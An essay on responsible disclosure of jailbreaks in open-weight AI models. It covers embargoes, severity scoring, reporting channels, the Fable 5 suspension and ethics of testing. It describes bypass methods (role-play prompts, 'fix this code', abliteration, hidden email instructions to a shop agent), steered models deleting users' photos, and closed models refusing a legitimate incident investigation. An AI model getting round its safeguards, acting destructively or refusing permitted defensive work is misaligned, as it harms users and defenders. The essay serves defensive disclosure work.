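An embargo is a period during which the person who found a flaw agrees not to publish it. For a hosted model, it gives the company time to repair the service. If the repair works, the attack no longer succeeds by the time it is published. For an open-weight model, the attack still works on every unprotected copy when the embargo ends, even after a year.

How much secrecy helps depends on whether the attacker controls the model. Someone who runs Gemma 4 at home and wants malware doesn't need a secret jailbreak, because they can abliterate the model. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that free tools can do this to smaller models in minutes. But a customer who chats with a shop's assistant can't edit its weights, and neither can a stranger who emails hidden instructions to the shop's agent. For them, a jailbreak may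 be the only way to make the model misbehave, and an embargo gives the shop time to add a filter before they learn of the jailbreak.

Several groups can still act on a flaw in weights that are already public:

| Who | What they can still do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Publish a warning or corrected weights, and fix the next release | Change the copies people already have |
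| Hosts that run the model for customers | Filter prompts and answers, or replace the weights on their servers | Protect anyone who runs the model elsewhere |
| Hubs such as Hugging Face | Put a warning on a repository, restrict it or remove it | Delete downloaded copies |
| Businesses with a product built on the model | Add a filter, take tools away from an agent, or switch models | Count on the developer to repair their copy |
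| Coordinators such as CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University | Pass the report to many companies at once | Make any of them act |

### Reproducing the flaw and judging its severity

Suppose a tester finds a role-play prompt that gets Meta's Muse Glimmer to answer 46 of 50 harmful requests. Before she tells anyone, she should repeat the test on a fresh copy whose checksum matches Meta's, using the official chat template. Otherwise a badly quantised file or her own software may be the cause. She should also send the 50 requests without the role-play. If the model answers three of them, the prompt makes a large difference. If it answers 40, she should instead report that the model rarely refuses.

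There is no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic has published an early draft of a scale for hacking jailbreaks, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It wrote the draft after a dispute in June 2026 over its model Claude Fable 5. The scale scores a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first gets CJS-0 without further scoring. Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it.

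Anthropic illustrates the first score with Log4Shell, a severe software flaw. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have scored highly. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

By this logic, a jailbreak of a downloadable model will often score zero, since an attacker who wants hacking advice can get the same answers from an abliterated copy. This seems right for advice but does not cover attacks on other people's systems. If hidden text in an email can make a shop's agent forward its customer records, the attacker gets data that an abliterated copy could not provide. Anthropic also lists the lack of a quick fix as a reason to raise a level, which fits this case well. The tester should therefore report separately what the jailbreak offers someone who runs the model and what it lets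 an outsider do to a business that uses it.

### Whether the flaw carries over to other models

A jailbreak found on one model may work on others. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cite 2023 work by Zou and colleagues on flaws that affect many systems at once. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) say that an attack on one system will likely succeed on another, but they don't say how often this happens.

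Two findings from 2026 are more specific, although neither measures how often a given prompt carries over from one model to another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describe research in which one of them combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. This suggests that families of techniques carry over to some models and not others, but it doesn't show that the same prompt worked on both. The evidence that abliteration carries over is stronger. The nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism tested abliterated versions of several open-weight models, including one from Meta and one from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and all failed its safety test.

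The tester can measure carry-over herself by running the same 50 requests, with and without the role-play, on local copies of Gemma 4 and Qwen3, whose Apache licences allow it. Suppose harmful answers rise with the role-play from two to 29 on Gemma 4 and from six to eight on Qwen3. She should then send the report to Google as well as Meta. A rise of two could easily be chance, so she has nothing urgent to tell Alibaba, Qwen3's developer.

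She should also try a few popular fine-tuned versions of Muse Glimmer, because they inherit most of its weights and their makers may not follow Meta's announcements. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, argues that capable open-weight models have brought uncontrolled fine-tunes into the scope of disclosure. She should not try the prompt on ChatGPT or Claude, whose terms forbid it without permission, but she can send it to their developers to test.

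### Writing the flaw report

For a hosted service, companies told Longpre and colleagues that the model's name is not enough. They also need the version, the user's location, and whether the user reached the model through a website, an API or another company's product. A local copy has its own equivalents, such as the repository and the quantisation. The tester's report on Muse Glimmer might contain these entries:

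| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Muse Glimmer, with repository, revision, checksum and quantisation |
| Settings | Official chat template, default sampling, no system prompt, no tools |
| Flaw | A role-play prompt makes the model answer requests it normally refuses |
| Evidence | 3 of 50 harmful answers without the prompt, 46 of 50 with it |
| Carry-over | Gemma 4: from 2 to 29; Qwen3: from 6 to 8 |
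| Who could suffer harm | Mainly businesses that let the public or incoming emails reach the model |
| Possible protection | An input filter for this kind of role-play; the tester has not tried one |
| Already public? | No; nobody else appears to have published it |
| Recipients | Meta, Google, three hosts, CERT/CC |
| Publication | The date, and what the tester will leave out |

Recipients particularly want to know whether the flaw is already public, or soon will be, so they can decide which reports to handle first. But of the 12 reporting systems Longpre and colleagues surveyed, only those of CERT/CC and Google ask for this information. The number of fields ranged from 7 on one of OpenAI's forms to 53 at MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports.

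If a flaw affects a dozen organisations, the reporter may have to fill in a dozen different forms, which Zhu and colleagues say could take a day or more. Their tool, FLARE-AI, is meant to replace these with a single report. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities and doesn't accept the material. Otherwise, the tool shows only the relevant questions, six of them compulsory, and suggests recipients based on the model named. The reporter can download the finished report without sending it to anyone.

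FLARE-AI grew out of a 2024 workshop whose participants called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes for AI, and better ways to share findings, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. When it was released in July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, so testers still had to contact most recipients themselves. Longpre and colleagues also leave flaws that spread through fine-tuning for future work, and these are the hardest to track for open-weight models.

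### Finding someone to tell

Testers should usually report a flaw to the developer first, but the developer may have no suitable channel for it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability disclosure programmes they have. Google and Meta are two of the largest American publishers of open weights. Google points users to the feedback buttons in its own products, which don't help someone who found a flaw in a downloaded copy of Gemma.

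OpenAI has more formal arrangements. Its *Terms & policies* index page lists a coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy, which defines good faith for people who find and report vulnerabilities. A separate outbound policy governs how OpenAI tells other organisations about vulnerabilities. Someone reporting a flaw to OpenAI needs the disclosure policy, but should check its scope before relying on it, because it may not cover jailbreaks.

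Even a developer with a reporting address may not answer. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI's safety address, with redacted evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that fear of liability may explain some of this silence, since a written record of a known risk could later help someone who sues the company.

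CERT/CC is a good next step when a developer doesn't answer or when many companies use the same model. Its staff review the report and, if they think it warrants action, contact the affected developers, vendors and integrators. They can also give the flaw a CVE number, which security teams use to track it. CERT/CC has handled reports about ordinary software since 1988, and no single vendor of such software can suppress a finding indefinitely.

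No coordinator knows everyone who runs a given open-weight model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centres that let organisations subscribe to tags, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3". Subscriptions could work even better for businesses that use Llama, because they would identify themselves by subscribing and the tester wouldn't have to find them.

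### Setting the date

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the traditional embargo in computer security as a few months. For a hosted model, the tester can tie the publication date to the company's fix. Downloaded weights won't get such a fix, so she should base the date on how long the hosts and businesses need to protect themselves. Six weeks might be enough to build and test a filter, though that is a judgement, not an established norm. In her first message, she should give the date and say that it stands even if nobody replies. She can extend it for a recipient who describes a specific fix and says when it will be ready. She can bring it forward if attackers are already using the flaw, because businesses she couldn't reach then need a warning.

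A tester who finds a flaw in a hosted model can publish the working prompt once the flaw is fixed. Old copies of an open-weight model stay vulnerable, so a tester shouldn't automatically release the prompt when she announces the flaw. A tester who reports through a confidential bounty may not control when either happens.

### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. Fable 5 adds safeguards against hacking requests, but researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past those safeguards.

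Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's paper because Anthropic asked for her opinion. She writes in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then turned its output, in several steps and partly by hand, into scripts that tested the repairs.

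Moussouris calls this ordinary defensive work and denies that it was a bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) treats it as a minor jailbreak and says that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The two accounts are compatible because a script that tests a fix often has to attempt the attack. This also makes it hard for a filter to distinguish defensive from offensive use.

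Accounts differ on how the finding reached the government. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the flaw to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called officials that night with its findings, and that at least five other companies called too. Politico reported that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. In all three accounts, officials knew of the flaw two days after the launch, which left Anthropic very little time to fix it first.

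On 12 June the government told Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the models. A source at Anthropic told Axios the company got 90 minutes and no details of the threat. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to act (Fortune, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). That afternoon the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

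The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also more often stops harmless coding requests, which then go to the weaker Opus 4.8. Moussouris objects in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that this slows down defenders while attackers can still use foreign and open-weight models.

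### The comparison with open-weight models

Anthropic's main defence was that other public models could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* made this argument on the day of the suspension and called the jailbreak narrow. Anthropic later reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 had all found the flaws described in Amazon's paper, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit.

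Kimi K2.7 matters most in this list because, as Techzine points out, it is open source. The US government could get Fable 5 switched off in an evening, but it couldn't delete the copies of Kimi K2.7 on people's disks. Withdrawing Fable 5 therefore did little to hinder an attacker who already had Kimi K2.7 and wanted to find those particular flaws.

The comparison is less convincing as a defence of the technique. If "fix this code" got past Fable 5's safeguards on easy code, it might also have done so on code whose flaws only a Mythos-class model could find. Tests on Amazon's examples can't rule that out. This may be close to what worried the government, since an official told Axios that it didn't see models below Mythos's level as national security threats. Semafor reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China of using the same method, but their evidence is unclear and Anthropic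 disputed it.

Anthropic also ran the comparison itself, with a great deal of money at stake, but it has some outside support. The founder of the security company GreyNoise Intelligence said what Fable 5 revealed was far from dangerous, GeekWire reports. Over 40 security leaders signed a letter arguing that other leading models had the same issue (Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026)). However, Moussouris, who also signed, says her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's paper.

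Anthropic argued that the industry needed a shared way to judge jailbreaks, so that companies and governments would know which ones call for urgent action. It drafted its severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Based on Anthropic's own test results, Amazon's finding would probably be rated CJS-0, because existing tools already gave attackers the same capability. Since the scale compares what a jailbreak provides with what available tools provide, a jailbreak of a closed model will score lower as open-weight models improve. This is a sensible way to measure added risk, but it lets a company excuse a weak safeguard by pointing to what someone else's model can do.

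Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but note that companies grading their own models have a reason to understate severity. They want developers to publish their criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. Techzine doubts that Chinese developers would follow a scale written by Anthropic, and notes that OpenAI was not among the named partners.

The dispute also led to a better reporting channel. Anyone can now send Anthropic a hacking-related jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that researchers may tell other affected developers, and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for reports, and the channel doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons.

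### Tech Against Terrorism's study

UK-based Tech Against Terrorism tested more than 130 models with hundreds of requests that someone planning an attack might make. It scored each model out of 100 for how consistently the model refused, giving more weight to more serious subjects. A model failed if it scored below 90 or gave one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. Three in five models failed. Open-weight and closed models scored about the same, but every abliterated model failed.

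Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, scored 97, and an abliterated version scored about 3. When the researchers said they were terrorists planning an attack with a vehicle, the original refused and the abliterated version listed 18 points.

Tech Against Terrorism says its score measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether anyone could act on it. Apart from one extremist chatbot, it found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups had used these models. The fall from 97 to 3 therefore shows that abliteration removed the refusals, as intended. It doesn't show that the answers would help much, which is an important question for an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024. A recent Alibaba model is a stronger example. Builds advertised as abliterated versions appeared online within a day of its release, and one that the researchers ran on a laptop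 answered requests about a toxin and explosives.

On 8 October 2026, the organisation sent its findings to the companies named in the report and invited comment. CBS News had published its story by 9 October, so the companies had about a day to respond.

A longer embargo on the abliterated Llama results would have protected hardly anyone, because the tools were free and public and Meta couldn't change copies that people had downloaded over two years. A month's notice would have been more useful for models that failed with their safeguards in place. Their hosts could have adjusted filters, and their developers could have tested how the models respond to users who claim to be researchers, since that claim made one open-weight model help seven to eight times as often. The companies could also have checked the results for mistakes, such as a wrong model version or chat template. One study can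 therefore need a short embargo for results nobody can fix and a longer one for the rest.

Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to make models harder to abliterate before release, and it wants public repositories to ban models stripped of their safeguards. An earlier article on its pilot study, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Guardrails Under Test*, also calls for obligations on inference providers, the companies that run models for others. A ban on hosted abliterated models would be easier to enforce than one on local copies.

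### Publishing prompts, outputs, datasets and modified weights

After disclosing the flaw, the tester still has to decide what to release. Other researchers need enough detail to check the result, and people who run the model need enough to protect themselves.

| Material | Why publish it | Why withhold it | A reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Others can repeat the test and build filters | A working jailbreak keeps working on old copies | Publish plain requests; describe a jailbreak in general terms and give the exact text to those who can act on it |
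| Outputs | Readers can check how the tester judged them | A correct answer is dangerous without the model | Publish labels and short, harmless fragments |
| Datasets | Different teams can compare models, and developers can train filters | Developers may train on the questions, which spoils later tests | Publish a sample; share the rest with known researchers |
| Modified weights | Others can repeat the exact experiment | Anyone who downloads them gets a model that rarely refuses, and nobody can recall it | Keep them private; publish the settings and results |

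Barton-Cooper and Gleave make a similar distinction for confidential bounties. They would let companies keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They also want exceptions that let researchers inform governments and other affected developers. For open weights, the timing of disclosure has to depend mainly on the set period, because the flaw is never completely fixed.

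The case for disclosure is strongest for numbers and methods. If a company can decide that a jailbreak of its own model was minor, outsiders need enough evidence to disagree. For example, almost everyone who argued about the severity of the findings in Amazon's paper did so without having read it. A business choosing between two models also needs to know that one of them fails, even if it never sees the prompt that causes the failure.

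Publishing modified weights is harder to justify. In late September 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards, according to Tech Against Terrorism. One more abliterated copy of an old, small model would therefore add little danger, but it would also add little knowledge, since a competent researcher could make their own. The first abliterated copy of a much more capable model would add more danger, although such copies of popular models usually appear within three days anyway. Testers can still choose not to publish that copy themselves, even though this won't stop others from doing so.

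Hugging Face doesn't appear to ban models merely because they lack refusals. Yacine Jernite, its head of machine learning and society, told CBS News that the company moderates continually and acts on models, datasets and apps that violate its content policy. He also said people should not equate "abliterated" with "harmful", because refusals can block useful work. Hugging Face used Chinese open-weight models to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, after advanced closed models mistook the investigation for an attack and refused to help. Jernite called some of Tech Against Terrorism's recommendations incompatible with open research.

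Jernite's example shows that defenders need models that will help them, but it doesn't show that every abliterated model should be available to everyone. A tester with a good reason to share one can put it in a gated repository and approve each request herself, though anyone she approves could upload it elsewhere. She also has to follow Hugging Face's content policy and the original model's licence.

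## Whether the developer's consent matters morally

People need consent for acts that would otherwise wrong someone, such as staying in another person's house. A critic doesn't need the author's consent to review a novel. A test on the tester's own machine uses none of the developer's computers, exposes none of its customers' data and can't interrupt its service. The tester could still wrong the developer by breaking a promise made when accepting the licence, using the model against the developer's wishes, or unfairly damaging the developer's reputation.

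### Release as consent

A developer that publishes weights knows that strangers will run them, change them and try to make them misbehave. On this view, it accepted those uses by freely choosing to publish anyway, and testing is one of the most predictable of them.

The argument is weak where it treats predicting a use as accepting it. A shopkeeper can predict that some customers will steal, but doesn't consent to theft by opening the shop. Releasing a model therefore counts as consent only to the uses the developer invites, and the licence is the best evidence of what those are. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, so a tester has its consent in writing and doesn't need to infer it. Meta invited people to modify Llama 4 but ruled out removing its safety measures, and an explicit refusal overrides any consent that publication might imply. The argument adds something only when the developer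 has stated no terms, for example when a student uploads a fine-tuned model without any.

Someone who accepts Meta's licence and then abliterates Llama 4 breaks a promise. That is a moral reason against the test whether or not a court would enforce the clause, but how strong a reason it is depends on what the promise protects. If someone promises not to look for dangers in a product that other people use, the promise mainly protects the seller from bad news. Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, once told customers not to publish reviews of its products without its consent. A New York court ordered it to stop in 2003.

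Meta's clause is easier to defend, because it also applies to people who want malware, and Meta invites researchers to ask about forbidden uses. A tester who could have used Gemma 4 instead, or who never asked Meta, has a poor excuse for breaking the promise. The excuse is much better if the tester's question is about Llama itself, Meta did not answer when asked, and the result could protect the people Llama affects.

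Some developers release weights for a narrow purpose. Suppose a university group publishes a small model that corrects Welsh spelling, and a tester finds that it will also explain in English how to stalk someone. The group never invited that test, but the result is worth knowing because anyone could still put the model in a chatbot. The group's stated purpose does limit what the tester can fairly conclude. She can warn businesses not to let the public chat with the model, but she shouldn't call it a failed chatbot, because the group never offered it as one.

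If someone leaked the weights, their release can't count as the developer's consent. Any case for testing them has to rest on the interests of other people.

### People who never agreed to the risk

When a letting agent screens applicants with an open-weight model, the applicants didn't choose the model and may not know it exists. The developer can accept risks on its own behalf but not on theirs, so whether anyone measures those risks shouldn't depend on the developer's consent.

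Developers also have reasons not to test their own models for dangers. A bad result can delay a release, put off customers or help someone who sues. Some developers test anyway, as OpenAI did when it fine-tuned gpt-oss to assist attacks before releasing it, but OpenAI decided what to test for.

In a 2024 post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Longpre and seven colleagues warn that restrictions can discourage honest researchers from studying flaws that malicious people already exploit. They add that companies had authorised only a relatively small, hand-picked group to test models that millions of people use. Their post concerns proprietary models, whose developers can close a researcher's account. Developers cannot do that to someone running open weights on their own hardware, so for open weights the argument is mainly a reason to ignore or rewrite restrictive licences, and it does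 not apply where the licence is permissive.

Outside tests can reveal problems that buyers would want to know about. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that independent testing found Chinese open-weight models far easier to jailbreak and hijack than American ones, and that several write less secure code for some users than for others. The think tank wants American companies to release more open-weight models, so these findings suit its case. They also don't apply equally to every Chinese model, since GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack that CAISI tried.

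The public interest supports a test only as far as the result could help someone. It gives a tester no reason to break a promise to Meta just to confirm again that people can abliterate an old Llama model.

### The White House and open weights

The case for unofficial tests would be weaker if the government tested the same models and published the results. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary programme in which developers give the government early access to their most advanced models for cybersecurity evaluation.

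CNA's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* reports, citing two unnamed sources, that officials told developers on 4 August that the programme would leave out open-weight models. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, also citing unnamed sources, says the exclusion extended to Chinese models. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said publicly that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation. His remarks are consistent with the reported decision but don't confirm it.

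These reports can't be checked against a published text, because the framework was still confidential in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The decision to exclude open-weight models may also have been short-lived. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached frontier-level capabilities. It would therefore be wrong to describe their exclusion as settled policy.

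Later remarks by two officials don't resolve the matter, because neither promised to test open weights. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that in October Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, said the group was considering how the government could verify companies' safety claims for itself. The group's chair, Jay Clayton, said that open-source models could serve good or "nefarious" purposes, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*.

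If the exclusion stands, it strengthens the public-interest argument a little, because an American open-weight model may be released without anyone outside the developer having checked it for hacking risks. But including these models wouldn't do much to replace outside testing. The programme concerns cybersecurity, so a charity couldn't use it to find out whether a model gives dangerous advice about self-harm. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that the purpose of an evaluation is to give the public a second opinion on a company's claims, which a secret evaluation can't do.

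The government can also test open weights after release, as CAISI did when it downloaded GLM-5.2 and published its findings. HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that the centre, apparently under a new name, has since stopped publishing assessments. HeadTopics is a news aggregator, so this needs confirmation. If true, it matters more to the public than the August decision, because people can no longer read the centre's new results.

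### Harm that a test can do

The developer's consent makes no difference when a test creates the danger it was meant to measure. For example, a working recipe for a toxin that leaks from the tester's disk is equally dangerous with or without consent. Testers can avoid most of this risk by stopping the model's answers early and measuring ability with harmless questions. They can leave the tests that remain risky to teams with experts and secure storage.

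Publishing test results can help attackers. People who can abliterate a local copy of the model learn little from them, but even a general description of a jailbreak could save time for someone who wants to attack a shop's AI assistant. The tester has to weigh that risk against the benefit of warning the shop. The developer can help her judge the risk, but its approval wouldn't protect the shop.

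The developer has a stronger claim when the developer itself is harmed. Suppose a tester runs a three-person company's medical model with the wrong chat template and reports that 30% of its answers are harmful, when the figure with the right template is 4%. Two hospitals cancel their contracts before the tester corrects the mistake. A false report like this might put the small company out of business, while Google could withstand a similar one about Gemma.

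Fair notice would probably have prevented the error, because the company would have spotted the wrong template. The tester could send the company the model's checksum, the settings, a sample of prompts and answers, and the claims she intends to publish, then allow two weeks for a reply. She should correct factual mistakes, print the company's response alongside the results, and publish on the date she gave even if the company objects. A right to respond is much weaker than a right to refuse, which would let any developer suppress an accurate result.

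Notifying the developer of a hosted model carries a risk, because the company could quietly fix the flaw and then deny that it existed. The developer of a downloaded model can't do this, since the tester still has the file. Testers of open-weight models therefore seldom have a good reason not to notify the developer.

### Comparisons with other kinds of testing

Security researchers treat products and services differently. Someone who buys a router and takes it apart at home doesn't normally ask the manufacturer first, but someone who wants to attack the manufacturer's website does. By this custom, a tester with a local copy of a model needs no consent but should usually tell the developer about a serious flaw before telling the public. The custom depends on the manufacturer being able to send a fix to every router, but a developer can't fix weights that people have already downloaded. It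 also depends on both sides agreeing about what counts as a flaw. A manufacturer would agree that a router is broken if it gives strangers access, but a developer may have wanted its model to explain how explosives work.

People who audit online platforms often deliberately break the platforms' terms of service. Two computer scientists at Northeastern University planned to test hiring websites for discrimination by posting fake jobs and creating fake applicants, which the sites forbade. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) a federal judge concluded that this would not violate the CFAA. The following year Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who had collected political advertisements through volunteers' browsers, saying the project put users' privacy at risk.

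Auditors justify methods such as creating fake accounts and collecting users' data by necessity, because they can only learn how a platform treats people by testing the live platform. A local tester often can't claim necessity, since she can choose a model with a permissive licence. She also needs less justification, because she uses neither of those methods. A local test also measures something different from an audit. If an employer uses Qwen3 to rank job applicants, testing a local copy can show whether the model prefers some names to others, but not whether the employer follows its ranking.

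Product testing is the closest match. Consumer Reports buys cars and loudspeakers in shops, so manufacturers can't supply a specially prepared sample or refuse to take part. Likewise, a downloaded model is the same file everyone else gets. Careless wording can also cause trouble. In 1970 the magazine wrote that instruments heard through a Bose loudspeaker tended to wander "about the room". Bose sued, and the trial judge found that the sound had moved along the wall instead. The Supreme Court ruled for the magazine in 1984 because Bose hadn't proved that the magazine knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The magazine might have avoided the dispute by showing Bose the sentence before printing it.

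Product testers normally test a product as supplied. If a tester abliterates a model and reports that it no longer refuses, she is reporting the effect of her own change. The result can still be relevant to the developer's decision to publish the weights, because strangers share abliterated copies within days. The tester has to say who removed the refusals. She also has to keep the altered copy secure, because other people could duplicate and use it.

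### Cruelty to models

A tester might also owe something to the model itself, if models can suffer. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", which is now in its usage policy. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, Anthropic said the ban was for extreme cases with "no discernible purpose" and did not apply to "model testing and research". Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic will enforce the ban mainly by letting Claude end conversations. The policy covers people who send inputs to Anthropic's products, so it doesn't apply to tests on local copies of other companies' models.

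Anthropic's announcement followed a viral GitHub project called AI Torture Chamber. Engadget's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026) notes the timing but says Anthropic did not mention the project, so the connection is a guess.

The project didn't use Claude. Independent en Español's *Hombre crea una “cámara de tortura” para IA* says its models came from Alibaba. Xataka's *Ya no quiero vivir así*, citing 404 Media, lists Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. The longer list may describe a related website, Research Chamber, which Tom's Hardware's *'AI Torture Chamber' triggers massive backlash for putting chatbots in simulated pain* treats as a separate project based on the first. Either way, these are small open-weight models that run on a home computer.

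The project relied on a technique that requires access to a model's activations. The software adds a fixed set of numbers to them, which pushes the model towards a chosen subject, in this case pain. The website then put the models through four scenarios. In one, a model could keep the "pain" or pass it to another model. In another, it could end the "pain" by answering "1", but would lose its latest saved state.

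Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) reported the numbers in *The Pain Axis*. They wrote 200 sentences in ten categories, five about kinds of pain and five about related things such as fear or harmless bodily sensations. For each of 25 open-weight models, they averaged the activations for the pain sentences and subtracted the average for the other sentences. They call the result a pain direction, and a model's activations can lie at different points along it.

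They then scored 420 short conversations along this direction, with zero as a model's average. Conversations in which a user mistreated the model scored +0.43, neutral ones −0.35, and those in which the user was suffering −0.60, so the direction doesn't simply track talk of suffering. However, Tagliabue and colleagues took the activations from the point where the model was about to reply, and they acknowledge that this test can't distinguish the model's own pain from that of whoever is speaking.

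Adding the direction to the activations during dull prompts about drawers and forms led the models to write that they were worthless or failures. In another test, steered Qwen 2.5 models pressed buttons that would delete a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% without steering.

Tagliabue and colleagues ran the button test on only three models, although Xataka reported that all 25 tended to choose whatever relieved the pain. The three models pressed harmful buttons even when they got nothing in return. In the revised paper of 31 October, the researchers conclude that steering seems to disrupt the models' avoidance of harm more than it makes them seek relief. Before the test, they had fine-tuned the three models to stop them from replying that an AI feels no pain. They do not claim to have shown that models can suffer.

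A model's vivid descriptions of pain are weak evidence that it feels pain. Tom's Guide's *An AI ‘torture chamber’ went viral* describes an experiment in which a developer, Lynn Cole, replaced the project's texts about pain with texts about constipation. The model reportedly began to complain that it couldn't pass stool. Tom's Guide had not verified Cole's account of a fault in the original code, but the experiment suggests that steering can make a model complain of a bodily problem it cannot have.

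Tom's Hardware objects to any talk of cruelty, arguing that language models predict text and have no feelings. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that Anthropic is training Claude to think it may be conscious and that this will make AI harder to control. Even if he is right about Anthropic, a tester who decides not to torment a local copy isn't training it to believe anything. Raconteur's *Chatbot 'wellness' obscures grotesque ethical violations of AI industry* complains that concern for models distracts from harm to people. The death threats that some critics sent to the project's author strengthen this complaint.

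Supporters of a limit reply that nobody knows whether models can suffer and that people would lose almost nothing by giving up pointless cruelty. Cameron Berg, who wrote the pain study with two others, called the project wrong. He argued that gratuitous cruelty can be corrosive even if the systems aren't conscious. This claim is about the effect on people who act cruelly, so researchers could test it without first settling whether models are conscious. Berg also said he was working on ethical standards like those for research on people and animals.

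A ban on everything that might distress a model would be too broad. The conversations that scored highest in the pain study involved gaslighting, repeated rejection and insults, and a safety tester may need to apply that kind of pressure to find out whether a model gives in. The ban would also rule out the study itself, which steered 25 models towards pain. A rule against needless cruelty would allow both the testing and the study, as Anthropic's exemption for research does.

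"Needless" is still hard to apply, because the engineer behind the project also wanted to find out whether the models would try to escape. A reasonable check is whether the set-up could answer that question. Without a comparison, such as steering towards fear or a button that does nothing, a tester can't tell an attempt to escape from confusion. A tester with a comparison can run as many trials as the answer requires and then stop, instead of leaving the models running for an audience.

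The developer's consent doesn't help a tester decide whether steering a model towards pain would wrong it. Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone steer it this way. If Qwen3 can suffer, that permission doesn't excuse cruelty, just as a breeder's permission doesn't excuse kicking a dog. If Qwen3 can't suffer, the tester does it no wrong, with or without Alibaba's permission.
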